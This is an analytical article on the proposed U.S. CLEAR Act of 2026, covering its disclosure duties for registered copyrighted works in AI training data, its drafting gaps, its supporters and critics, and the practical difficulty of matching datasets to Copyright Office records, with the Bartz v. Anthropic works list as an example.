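# The Schiff–Curtis CLEAR Act on disclosing copyrighted works in AI training data

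## The bill, its sponsors and where it stands

The *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, is a U.S. Senate bill that would require anyone who trains or releases a generative AI model (one that produces text, images, music or video) to tell the government which registered copyrighted works were in the training data. The government would publish the answers. Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, introduced the bill as S. 3813 on 10 February 2026. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

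### Copyright and model training

The bill defines a generative AI model as a combination of computer code and numerical values. Training sets these values. A developer collects a very large number of examples, such as books, photographs or songs, runs them through the model and adjusts the values until the model reproduces the patterns in the examples well enough to make new material of the same kind. Developers often collect the examples by making digital copies without the owners' permission, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*. It cites a survey that counted more than 150 American lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies, most of them over this copying.

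Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy it, along with some other rights. It protects the particular work, such as the words of a novel or the recording of a song, but not ideas or general style, so a song in the manner of a well-known band does not necessarily infringe. Protection begins automatically when the author writes the work down or records it. Registration is a separate, voluntary step in which the owner applies to the U.S. Copyright Office, pays a fee and deposits a copy. An owner generally needs a registration before suing for infringement, but many protected works are unregistered.

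Fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts decide case by case whether a use qualifies, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Courts have not settled whether training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, although the White House and many AI companies hold that it is.

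An owner who wants to argue the point first has to know that a developer used the work, and usually there is no way to find out. The Office of Senator Peter Welch, in a one-page summary of a related bill, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks TRAIN Act of 2025* (2025), wrote that very few AI companies share how they trained their models and that current law does not oblige them to tell creators anything. The finished model consists of code and numbers, with no list of the works used to train it. Owners can look for similarities in its output. The novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that an AI system could generate storylines that ripped off his work, and that finding this out felt like a theft of everything he had written, as Giella (2026) recounts in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. But resemblance is weak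 evidence that a model was trained on a book, because the model can pick up the plot from reviews and fan sites. An owner who claims that a model's output infringes must prove actual copying, and the Congressional Research Service notes that evidence of training on the work might help to show it.

### What the bill would require

A developer (the bill's term is "person") would have to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The notice would give "a sufficiently detailed summary" of each registered work in the training dataset, plus the dataset's web address if it is public. For a new model, the notice would be due at least 30 days before the first commercial use or release. For models in use or released before the Act takes effect, it would be due within 30 days after the Register issues rules on the form and content of notices. The Register would put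 every notice in a public online database. If a developer used a registered work and filed no notice, the work's owner could sue in federal court. The judge could impose a civil penalty of at least $5,000 for each missing notice, order the developer to stop using the work until it files the notice, and award the owner's legal fees. Civil penalties could not exceed $2.5 million per developer in any year, and the money would go to the Copyright Office. The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment.

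The bill would not change whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. It requires no license and does not alter fair use. It also does not provide for paying creators for the use of their work, although Schiff spoke of "making sure creators are fairly compensated" in the sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026).

The announcement differs from the bill's text in other ways. It describes a notice covering "all copyrighted works", due before a model's public release, and press accounts such as PetaPixel's *This Bill Would Force AI Companies to Disclose Copyrighted Works* (2026) also refer to copyrighted works in general. The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and sound recordings from before 1972 that the Office lists under a separate provision. It would also require a company to file if it uses a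 model commercially but only internally, or shares it privately with one other firm.

### Schiff's 2024 bill

Schiff introduced an earlier bill on this subject, the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* (H.R. 7913), on 9 April 2024, when he was a member of the House of Representatives. It was one of several attempts at the time. The copyright lawyer Chauvet (2024) notes in *The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act* that Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer had already proposed that the Federal Trade Commission write rules on training data, and that a bipartisan Senate working group had urged committees to consider whether developers should face transparency requirements.

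Like the 2024 bill, the 2026 CLEAR Act includes a notice, a "sufficiently detailed summary", a public database and a $5,000 minimum penalty, but most of the detailed terms have changed. The sponsors' announcement nonetheless presents it as the same legislation, reintroduced.

| | H.R. 7913 (2024) | CLEAR Act, S. 3813 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Anyone who creates, or significantly alters, a training dataset used to build a generative AI system | Anyone who uses a training dataset in connection with training or releasing a generative AI model |
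| Which works count | Any work under U.S. copyright | Registered works only, including listed pre-1972 sound recordings |
| Deadline, new models | 30 days before consumers get access | 30 days before first commercial use (internal use included) or any release |
| Deadline, existing models | 30 days after the Act takes effect | 30 days after the Register issues rules |
| Penalty | Mandatory, at least $5,000 | At the court's discretion, at least $5,000 for each missing notice |
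| Cap | None | $2.5 million in civil penalties per person per year |
| Who may sue | No provision for suits by owners | The owner of a registered work that a developer used without filing |

The last row shows the largest change. The 2024 text made a penalty compulsory without naming anyone to impose it. A one-page summary from the Office of Representative Adam Schiff, *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act*, gave that job to the Copyright Office. The CLEAR Act moves enforcement into the courts and lets owners bring cases themselves, through a private right of action. John Josephson, who runs the music rights company SESAC, called the new bill "revised and strengthened" in *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026), a set of endorsers' statements that Schiff's office released the day after the bill was introduced. That is fair on enforcement, but the new bill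 is weaker on coverage because it leaves out unregistered works, such as photographs and blog posts, that the 2024 bill included.

The CLEAR Act also fixes a timing problem in the 2024 bill, which gave developers of existing systems 30 days from the effective date to file a notice but gave the Register 180 days from the same date to write the rules. Notices could have been due five months before the Register had to explain what form they should take. Under the CLEAR Act, the filing period for existing models begins only when the rules are issued.

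Chauvet had also collected objections to the 2024 bill. Developers might find it too burdensome to identify millions of works, especially for systems already on the market. Inconsistent summaries might fill the database with entries that nobody could search. The Copyright Office, which was rebuilding its computer systems, might also struggle to run the database. Limiting the duty to registered works reduces the burden on developers somewhat. To help with the Office's operating costs, the CLEAR Act lets it keep the penalty money, but this is an odd way to fund a database because the Office receives less when developers comply better.

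### Who supports it

The sponsors' announcement names 34 endorsers. Half are music organizations, including the Recording Academy, the National Music Publishers Association, the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, and ASCAP, BMI and SESAC, which collect royalties for songwriters. Endorsers from film, television and voice work include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Directors Guild, the stage and film crews' union IATSE, the National Association of Voice Actors and the Television Academy. The writers' groups are the Authors Guild and both branches of the Writers Guild, and the visual artists' groups are the Concept Art Association, the Professional Photographers of America and the American Society for Collective Rights Licensing. The rest include a scientific publishers' association, the Copyright Clearance Center and an AFL-CIO department for professional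 employees.

The new list includes all of the 22 organizations that backed the 2024 bill except the Human Artistry Campaign. The 13 newcomers include one AI developer, Bria, which trains its models only on licensed content. Disclosure would burden Bria much less than a rival that gathered its data from the open web, so its support is weak evidence of how other developers see the bill.

Some supporters back the bill more strongly than others. The Songwriters Guild of America supported it "in principle" and hoped to help pass "the best version" of it. The Music Artist Coalition wants AI policy to deliver clarity, consent and compensation, and credited the CLEAR Act with clarity. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an umbrella group for creators and copyright businesses, is not listed as a supporter. It thanked the sponsors on the day of introduction, then asked for "appropriately crafted and effective"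 legislation. It described a duty covering unlicensed works and businesses that offer AI systems to the public, which is narrower than the bill's duty because the bill also covers licensed works.

The most conspicuous absence among the bill's endorsers is the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios and did not endorse the 2024 bill either. mxdwn, a music news site relaying a report in the trade paper Deadline, attributed this to disagreement among the studios about how to respond to AI and to the industry's position that existing copyright law is sufficient. Consistent with this explanation, the Motion Picture Association (2026) commended the White House in March 2026 for recognizing the courts as the proper forum for disputes over AI training. No statement by the association for or against the CLEAR Act has surfaced.

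### Its course in Congress

The bill was introduced on 10 February 2026 and went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. The official text and the Copyright Office's list of bills, *Legislative Developments*, both carry that date. Some websites give a later one. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CLEAR Act Introduced*, for example, puts the introduction on 16 March and cites a PetaPixel article published that day.

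Nothing suggests that the committee has acted on the bill. At the end of August the bill tracker PRIA, in *CLEAR Act*, still listed its status as "Introduced", with no recorded votes and Curtis as the only cosponsor. On 17 November the Congressional Research Service included it among the bills and proposals that Congress might consider. On 18 June the same committee unanimously advanced another AI bill, the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, and the studios applauded the move in the *MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act* (2026). That bill had been introduced 14 months earlier, so ten months without apparent action on the CLEAR Act need not mean that the committee has rejected it.

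The CLEAR Act has no companion bill in the House. The online article *Congress Wants AI Companies to Show Their Receipts* mistakenly identifies the TRAIN Act, H.R. 7209, as the companion. The TRAIN Act has its own Senate version, S. 2455, which Schiff also sponsors, and it works differently. It would let copyright owners who suspect that a developer used their work subpoena the relevant training records. The Congressional Research Service pairs the two TRAIN Act bills and lists only a Senate number for the CLEAR Act.

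Schiff is the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the Judiciary Committee's intellectual property subcommittee. On 12 May 2026 the subcommittee questioned the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, at an oversight hearing on the Copyright Office. AI was one of the two topics that took up most of the discussion, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Schiff presented the CLEAR Act as a way for creators to learn when developers train on their work, as IPWatchdog reported in *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence*. President Trump had tried to dismiss Perlmutter, and she was back at work under an appeals court's injunction while the case waited at the Supreme Court. The outcome matters for the bill because it lets the Register decide the form and content of every notice.

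A bill that has not become law when a Congress ends is dead, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number. The 2024 bill, H.R. 7913, died this way. LegiScan's *Comments* page for it marks it "Dead" and lists its last action as referral to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Schiff and Curtis both hold seats until January 2031, so either could reintroduce the CLEAR Act in the 120th Congress, where it would compete with other bills for attention. Giella's 26 November survey of the AI copyright bills that the new Congress might take up covers the TRAIN Act at length and three other proposals briefly, but omits the CLEAR Act.

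The bill is best looked up by number because the 119th Congress has other CLEAR Acts. These include Senator Tom Cotton's *CLEAR Act of 2025* (S. 3305), which is also before the Judiciary Committee, and S. 3520, which concerns law enforcement by the Forest Service.

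## Who must file, and for which models

Under the CLEAR Act, a "person" must file a notice if that person "uses a training dataset in connection with" training or releasing a generative AI model. The bill defines "generative AI model" and "training dataset" but not "person" or "uses", and most of the hard cases depend on what it means to use a dataset.

### The definitions

The Dictionary Act, which sets default meanings for words in federal statutes, fills one of these gaps. It defines "person" to include companies, associations and partnerships as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. Courts also presume that the word excludes governments, so federal agencies and perhaps state universities would not have to file.

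The bill's filing requirement would apply to "any person or entity", as the law firm Snell & Wilmer writes in *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026). That includes a student who trains a music generator at home and posts it online. Public descriptions of the bill tend to be narrower. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff and IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* both refer to "companies". An engineer who runs the training for an employer also uses the dataset in the everyday sense. A court would probably hold the employer responsible, but nothing in the bill rules out a suit against the engineer.

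The bill defines artificial intelligence as any automated system built for "a task typically associated with human intelligence or cognitive function", which includes even a chess program from the 1980s. This breadth does little harm, because the term matters only in defining a generative AI model, whose code and numerical values must be designed to produce "expressive material", such as prose, pictures or sound. That definition covers chatbots, image generators, translation systems and the next-word predictor in a phone keyboard, whatever they cost to build, but not fraud detectors or route planners.

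The CLEAR Act does not define "expressive," which leaves some cases in doubt. A speech recognizer, for instance, outputs text, but the expression in it is the speaker's. The TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners subpoena training records, has a narrower test. According to Senator Peter Welch's *TRAIN Act of 2025 Section by Section Summary* (2025), it covers a model that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to make synthetic content, wording that fits a speech recognizer poorly.

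The Act defines a training dataset as any "collection of individual units of material", plus any annotations, without mentioning training. Schiff's 2024 bill limited the term to expressive material used to train a generative model. Without those limits, the definition covers even a folder of holiday photographs or a library catalog.

The only limit is therefore the phrase "in connection with the training or release", which is loose. If a company tests a finished model on a collection of short stories before releasing it, the model learns nothing from the stories, but the company has still used a collection of material in connection with a release. A court might avoid this result by looking at the section's heading, which refers to works used "in building" models.

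Read literally, the bill would require even a developer whose data contains no registered works to file, although there would be nothing to summarize in the notice. Nobody could enforce that duty, because no copyright owner would have a right to sue. In practice, the bill affects any developer whose data includes at least one registered work, and a large collection of web pages almost certainly includes one.

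### Training, adapting and passing on a model

A laboratory that trains a generative model from scratch clearly must file, because it uses a dataset to train the model. The duty extends to the smaller collections that laboratories use after the main training run, such as sample answers by hired writers, whether or not the laboratory licensed the material. If two organizations train a model together, both use the dataset. The bill has no provision for a joint notice, so the Register would have to decide whether one filing is enough.

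Most people who make models, however, start from someone else's. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical values for anyone to download. Another firm can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection so that it does a particular job better. Suppose a three-person firm downloads one of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models and fine-tunes it on 5,000 magazine articles about cooking. The firm plainly has to file a notice for the registered articles. It is less clear whether it must also file one for the text Alibaba originally used to train the model, which the firm has never seen.

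The better reading is that the firm used Alibaba's model, not its dataset, so it need not file anything for the original text. A copyright owner could answer that the original dataset shaped the values the firm is releasing, so the firm is using the dataset "in connection with" a release. Under that reading, the firm would have to provide information it usually cannot get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

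In a similar situation, the 2024 bill required someone who altered a dataset to report only the works used to alter it, and only if the alteration was significant. The CLEAR Act's sponsors removed both limits. The first would have helped the cooking firm show that it need not report the original text. Without the second, fine-tuning on ten registered articles is enough to trigger a notice.

On the better reading, each developer reports only the data it added. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, traced large family trees in which people fine-tuned models that others had already fine-tuned. A copyright owner who wanted to know all the data used to train one of these models would also have to read the notices for every model it descends from. The bill does not require a notice to name the model that was fine-tuned, although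 the Register could probably add that requirement through the rules on what notices must contain.

A website that hosts other people's models handles their weights but uses no dataset, so it need not file. Nor must a cloud company that rents out access to an open model, even though it may well be releasing the model in the ordinary sense. The word "release" still matters when a company has done none of the training itself. If a publisher hires a contractor to train a model on the publisher's archive and then puts the model on sale, the publisher has used the dataset in connection with the release.

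People often shrink a model to run on a laptop by storing its values less precisely, a process called quantization. Some methods run a few hundred passages of text through the model to work out how to round the values. Those passages meet the bill's definition of a training dataset, and a person who publishes the smaller model has used them in connection with a release. Read literally, the bill requires a notice if any of the passages comes from a registered work.

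### Suppliers, synthetic data and retrieval

The CLEAR Act does not seem to require filings from organizations that collect training data but leave the training to others. It shifts the duty from the creator of a dataset to its user, and in ordinary English the user is the customer. A copyright owner might argue that a company that assembles data to a laboratory's order is also using it in connection with training. But the TRAIN Act, which Schiff also sponsors, expressly includes third-party dataset curators in its definition of a developer, according to PPC Land. The CLEAR Act has no similar wording, which suggests that it does not cover a supplier that trains nothing.

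This change moves the work to people who may know less about the data. Engine, a startup lobbying group, objected to a California disclosure bill, A.B. 412, arguing that developers draw most training data from large licensed or open-source datasets and cannot feasibly check the copyright in each item. A supplier could do that checking once for all its customers, but under the CLEAR Act every customer would have to do it or buy the results from the supplier.

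Developers also train models on the output of other models, which they call synthetic data. This can hide the original works. Suppose one company trains a model on a million novels, and a second company trains its own model on stories the first model generated. The second company's dataset contains the stories, and the Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. Unless the stories reproduce passages from registered novels, the second company has nothing to report. The novels belong in the first company's notice. If that company never files one, the novelists will not learn of either use.

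The answer may change when the second company supplies the originals itself. Developers sometimes give a model a set of articles, ask it to rewrite them, and train a new model only on the rewrites. The bill's definition seems to cover the articles because they are a collection of material used in connection with training, even though the new model does not train on them directly. Here the loose drafting helps copyright owners, since under the narrower 2024 definition the company would have had a good argument for leaving the articles out.

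Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and feed the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. This does not change the model's values. The bill's definition of "training dataset" covers a company's store of these documents, even though the company uses it to answer questions and not to train a model. A copyright owner could argue that a company that launches a chatbot with its document store uses the store in connection with a release. This argument is weak because it ignores the ordinary meaning of "training". The creative industries themselves treat the two uses as distinct. The Copyright Alliance (2025) described its members as licensing works both for training and for retrieval. If the company later trains a model on the retrieved documents, it must file.

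So a newspaper whose articles a chatbot retrieves every day might learn nothing from the public database. The same is true for a copyright owner whose work was used to train a classifier, a model that sorts material instead of producing it. A developer could train a spam filter or a song-recognition system on millions of registered works and would owe no notice, because the system generates nothing expressive. The CLEAR Act would not have required a notice for a non-generative tool like the legal research system in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), one of the early fair use rulings against an AI developer. A classifier's training data might still be covered if a laboratory used the classifier to choose training material for a chatbot, since the bill's phrase "in connection with" could be read that broadly.

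### Foreign developers

The bill does not address developers outside the United States. Courts presume that a federal statute governs only conduct within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model in Hangzhou and offers it to Americans has used the dataset in China but released the model partly in the United States. A copyright owner would argue that the bill regulates the American release, while the laboratory would point to its use of the data in China. The text supports either argument. Even an owner who won might find it hard to collect from a developer with no American assets.

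The answer matters a great deal because so many American models are built on foreign ones. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported Alibaba's own count of more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻.

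If the Chinese developers did not file, the notices for these American models would cover only the small amount of data added to the Chinese base models. The bill would also give American companies a reason to build on foreign models, since a company that trained its own model from scratch would have to disclose far more.

### No threshold and no exemption

The CLEAR Act's requirements don't depend on a developer's size, revenue or computing power. The act also drops the 2024 bill's limit to systems designed for consumers. By contrast, a draft House bill on catastrophic AI risks would apply to "large developers", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and the TRAIN Act excludes noncommercial end users.

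A very large number of people might have to file. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025 and noted that they increasingly publish their own fine-tuned models. By late 2026 the site held more than 3 million public models, according to *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), whose figures appear on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face最新报告*, 2026). The total had grown by about 530,000 in the first seven months of the year, or some 2,500 a day. Constellation Research notes that 180 to 210 new models built on Qwen alone appeared each day.

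These figures overstate the number of notices the bill would require. Many of the models generate nothing expressive, and others are copies or conversions that involved no dataset. Still, if only one new model in ten needed a notice, the Copyright Office would receive about 250 a day from this one site. Some would come from people who barely know they have published a model, since software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the site's new repositories (project pages for models, datasets or apps) in September 2026. An agent is not a person under the bill, so the duty would fall on whoever set it to work.

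EFF, a digital rights group, complained in 2025 that California's A.B. 412 would give a two-person startup the same compliance burden as Google or Meta. The complaint is only partly fair when applied to the CLEAR Act, because a startup that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents has a short list to check. But a startup with no legal department that trains on a copy of the open web has a list nearly as long as Google's.

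The best argument against a size threshold is that the harm to an owner does not depend on the developer's size. Two people with modest equipment can train a music generator on 10,000 songs, and the songwriters have as much interest in knowing about it as they would if Google had done it. But most models on Hugging Face pose little risk to owners because few people use them. According to 华尔街见闻, about 86% have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Requiring a notice only after a model passes some number of downloads could spare nearly every hobbyist and still cover almost all use. Congress would have to drop the requirement to file before release, at least for small developers, and add a separate test for models that companies offer as a service without releasing the weights.

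### The libraries' objection

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL), which represents large university and government libraries in the United States and Canada, publicly opposed the bill in February 2026. Klosek and McColgan (2026), in *Public Policy Briefing*, argue that the bill's definitions will almost certainly cover libraries that train and release models for research and teaching. They argue that reporting is unworkable at the scale of library collections and object that the bill has no exception for research or education. They also fear that individual liability would harm the library profession.

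They overstate the duty by extending it to unregistered works, but their worry about individuals is better founded than it may look. Even if a state university is not a "person" under the Act, the librarian who ran the training might be.

The objection is stronger because much of this work is probably legal. ARL's *Public Policy Briefing* had earlier interpreted a 2025 Copyright Office report as suggesting that training models for research is likely fair use. A library could therefore be penalized for not reporting lawful copying.

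Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that it does not cover much of the AI that libraries use, such as tools for searching or classifying a collection. A library would apparently never have to file a notice for a generative model that it builds for study and keeps private, because the deadlines run from commercial use or release. Libraries also generally have better records of what they hold than a company that has copied the web. That leaves models that a library publishes so that other scholars can check or extend the work. Companies may be able to use these models too, so an exemption for research could become a way around the law. The image generator Stable Diffusion shows how this could happen. A university group in Munich helped develop it, a German nonprofit assembled its training data, and the company Stability AI built a business on it.

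A narrow exemption could meet this concern. It might cover nonprofit libraries, archives and schools that train models for research or teaching, and end when anyone uses the model commercially. The commercial user would then have to file, using the library's record of the training data. Congress could protect staff by borrowing from copyright law, which requires courts to waive statutory damages if a nonprofit library or its employee had reasonable grounds to believe that the copying was fair use. California's lawmakers took a simpler route in A.B. 412 by exempting universities and government bodies. EFF welcomed the change but pointed out that it did not cover independent developers, open-source projects and nonprofits.

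Klosek and McColgan think even an exemption modeled on existing protections for libraries would fail. Much of what libraries preserve, such as letters, photographs and local recordings, may still be under copyright, and its registration status is often unclear. A library unsure whether it owed a notice might decide not to use the material.

This is a strong argument against an exemption with conditions, because a library that turned out not to meet them would have to file notices for works it could not identify. It is much weaker against excluding libraries from the bill, since registration would then make no difference to them. ARL knows that such terms are possible, because Klosek and McColgan reported that a library coalition had negotiated language excluding libraries from liability under the NO FAKES Act. ARL has also not explicitly opposed the TRAIN Act, another disclosure bill, according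 to its *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. A complete exclusion would suit libraries best, but a company could then build on a library's published model without anyone having to disclose the works used to train that model.

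## Which works count, and how a developer would find them

The bill covers only registered works still under copyright. To comply, a developer would have to search a training dataset, which may hold billions of documents, for those that match an entry in the Copyright Office's records.

### Why only registered works

Nothing in the bill explains why it covers only registered works, but one practical reason is obvious. Copyright is automatic, so a developer required to list every protected work in a copy of the web would have to list nearly all of it, most of it by people the developer could not name. Registration leaves a public record with a title and a claimant. Unregistered owners could also do less with the information in a notice. American owners cannot sue for infringement without registering, and if they register only after the infringement began, they usually cannot get statutory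 damages, which a court can award without proof of loss.

The argument from lawsuits is partly circular. An owner can register after discovering a use and then sue for actual losses, but the notice is supposed to be how owners discover the use. Under the CLEAR Act, owners would have to pay for registration before knowing whether anyone had trained on the work.

Most of what people publish falls outside the bill because it isn't registered with the Copyright Office. According to *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), the Office registered 415,780 claims in fiscal 2025, covering millions of works. People upload far more photographs than that in a day. Almost nobody registers product reviews or blog posts, and many professional photographers don't register their work because they produce too many pictures. Most foreign works are also unregistered, since few authors abroad have had a reason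 to register in the United States.

The bill also leaves out works whose copyright has expired, and these can be hard to identify. Works published in the United States from 1931 to 1963 lost protection after 28 years unless the owner renewed the copyright, so a developer who finds a registration for a 1955 novel must look for a renewal too. The bill's wording creates doubt about older works, because it counts works registered "under section 408", a provision that took effect in 1978. Congress probably did not mean to exclude every novel and song registered before then, but a developer facing a penalty could argue that it did.

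The limit would give photographers, illustrators, bloggers and foreign publishers a reason to register, because otherwise they could not expect to see their works in a notice or sue over a missing one. The Office has made registration easier for some of them. Since February 2026, artists have been able to register 2 to 20 two-dimensional artworks from the same calendar year for one fee, according to *Administrative Developments at the Copyright Office* (2026). The Office accepts up to 750 photographs in one application, but a photographer with 50,000 pictures online would still need 67. The Office also proposed higher fees in March 2026, and Perlmutter acknowledged that some of the increases are substantial.

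The bill sets no date by which an owner must have registered. A developer could search the records in March, find no entry for a novel and file its notice without it, even though the novelist had applied in February. If the Office approves the application in June, the registration takes effect from the day in February when the Office had the form, the fee and the copy, so the novel was a registered work in March, although no search could have shown it. This would happen often, because the average claim took 4.1 months to examine in the first half of fiscal 2026. The Register's rules could solve the problem by letting developers rely on the records as they stood on a certain day.

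### The Berne Convention

More than 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which the United States joined in 1989. Under Article 5(2), authors' enjoyment and exercise of their rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Registration is a formality, which is why American law lets the owner of a foreign work sue for infringement without it. The CLEAR Act makes no such exception for foreign works, so a French novelist with no American registration could not expect a notice or sue over its absence.

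Supporters can answer that Berne protects an author's control over uses such as copying, translation and performance, not a right to learn about those uses, and that the bill does not change infringement suits. But Article 5(1) also entitles foreign authors to any rights a country "may hereafter grant" to its own nationals, and the ban on formalities covers those rights too. If the power to sue over a missing notice is a new right of authors, Congress should not require foreign authors to register to get it.

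The bill probably complies with the Berne Convention, because it creates a reporting duty whose penalties go to the Copyright Office, and such a duty is hard to describe as an author's right in a work. American law has also long denied statutory damages and legal fees to foreign owners who did not register in time, and no international tribunal has ruled against that practice. Even if the bill did conflict with the convention, an American court would not strike down the registration requirement, since Congress made clear on joining that the convention has no direct force in domestic law. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by waiving registration for foreign works, but developers would then have to identify millions of works that do not appear in any American record.

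### What the records contain

A registration record gives a work's title, authors, claimant, type and publication status, and sometimes a book's ISBN, the number that publishers assign to each edition. It does not include the work itself, so a developer has no text, sound or picture to compare with a file.

The work is in the deposit copy that the owner sends with the application. Anyone can inspect the deposits that the Office still holds, but people can generally get copies only with the owner's permission, under a court order or for use in a lawsuit. The Office may discard deposits of published works after some years. Some deposits never contained the full work. EFF points out that software companies can register proprietary code without revealing it to the public, and a news publisher that registers a batch of updates to its site sends only portions of the home page.

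The records themselves are much easier to get. In January 2026 the Office released a bulk file of about 22 million registrations made between 1 January 1978 and 27 June 2025. *Copyright Office Releases Updated Version of Copyright Registration and Recordations Bulk Dataset* (2026) describes these as nearly all of the Office's digital registrations. Anyone can download the file, and one version is a spreadsheet with one registration per row. The file also has about 15 million other records, according to the Office's *United States Copyright Office Datasets*, which warns users not to rely on the data for legal matters.

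The file lacks the newest registrations and those from before 1978. If registrations have continued at the fiscal 2025 rate, the Office has registered roughly 600,000 more claims since the file's last entry. The previous edition stopped in July 2021 and went without a major update for more than three years. A developer can look up newer registrations in the Office's online search system. For works registered before 1978, it would have to use the 41.5 million scanned index cards or the scanned record books.

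One of EFF's arguments against California's A.B. 412 in 2026 was that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable "list" of copyrighted works. This is literally wrong for registered works, because the bulk file is machine-readable and free. But EFF's practical point is mostly right, because the file lists registrations rather than works, is out of date, and doesn't let a developer with an unlabeled photograph search by appearance.

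### Matching a dataset to the records

A developer would first have to identify each file from a title page, a catalog entry or the contents. A language model can do much of this for text. The developer would then put names and titles into a standard form, so that "J. R. Smith" can match "Smith, John R.", and search the records for possible matches. Because so many works share titles, the developer would also compare the author, date and type of work. The developer would then merge copies of the same work, check whether the copyright had expired, and have a person review doubtful cases.

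Group registrations complicate the search. One record can cover hundreds of photographs, or a month of a newspaper. A registration for a newspaper issue generally covers the articles the publisher fully owns, but not an article whose copyright a freelance writer kept. The record may not show which articles are covered, so the developer could find the registration for the issue and still not know whether it covers the article in the dataset.

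One file can also contain several works. A recording of a pop song usually has at least two, the composition and the recorded performance. A music publisher often owns the composition and a record label the recording, and either may have registered its work without the other doing so. Software that recognizes the recording by its sound would not show whether the composition was registered, so the developer would have to search for each. A film can contain a registered screenplay and a dozen registered songs, and a translated novel contains both the translation and the original.

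The bill doesn't say how much of a work has to be in a dataset before the work counts. A review that quotes one sentence of a novel hardly puts the novel in the dataset, but a website's copy of the first three chapters probably does. Millions of pages with song lyrics, long quotations and fan transcripts fall between these two cases, and a search by title would miss them because the page's title is different from the work's.

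Duplicates are easier. A program can give each file a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and discard any file whose code matches an earlier one. But changing a single character changes the code, so two scans of the same book would both remain. To catch those, the developer has to compare the wording.

### Small error rates and long lists

Even a very accurate program would produce a mostly wrong list from a dataset copied from the web, because so few of the documents belong on the list. Suppose the dataset has 1 billion documents, of which 1 million are registered works. If the program finds all of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 999 million documents, it adds about 10 million false entries. About 9% of the 11 million entries on the list would then be correct.

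For the list to be 90% right, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one unregistered document in 9,000. Checking the list by hand, at one entry a minute, would take about 90 working years. The developer could instead run a second program over the 11 million entries. If it also made mistakes 1% of the time, independently of the first, about 100,000 false entries would remain and the list would be 91% right. More would remain in practice, because the two programs would tend to fail on the same items. If a photograph has no caption and the record has no image, for example, both programs lack the same information.

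A stricter program would wrongly flag fewer documents but would miss some registered works. The bill penalizes omissions but not false entries, so a cautious developer would file the longer list. An owner who found her work in the public database would then have little reason to believe the entry.

### The works list in Bartz v. Anthropic

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the AI company Anthropic, produced the largest real list of this kind. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis in 2021 and the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. It also downloaded a catalog with each collection, with fields for title, author and ISBN, according to the *Order on Fair Use*, in which Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use but the pirated library was not.

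Alsup certified a class of owners on 17 July 2025. He left out a third pirate collection, Books3, because its files had less catalog data and identifying titles and authors would be "too problematic", as quoted in MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) restates the criteria. A book needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number). Its owner also needed to have registered it within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

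Anthropic gave the files to the authors' lawyers, who built the list. Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains that the lawyers took most of the ISBNs and ASINs from the text of the files, the pirate catalogs and the registrations. They got titles, authors and publishers from commercial ISBN databases, and registration numbers and claimants from Copyright Office records. They reviewed entries by hand where they could.

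About 3 million files were duplicates. Another 2.5 million works were in languages other than English, and most had no American registration. That left 1.5 million English-language works. Owners had never registered many of these or had registered them too late, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*, which took the figures from the settlement's website. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the number of files.

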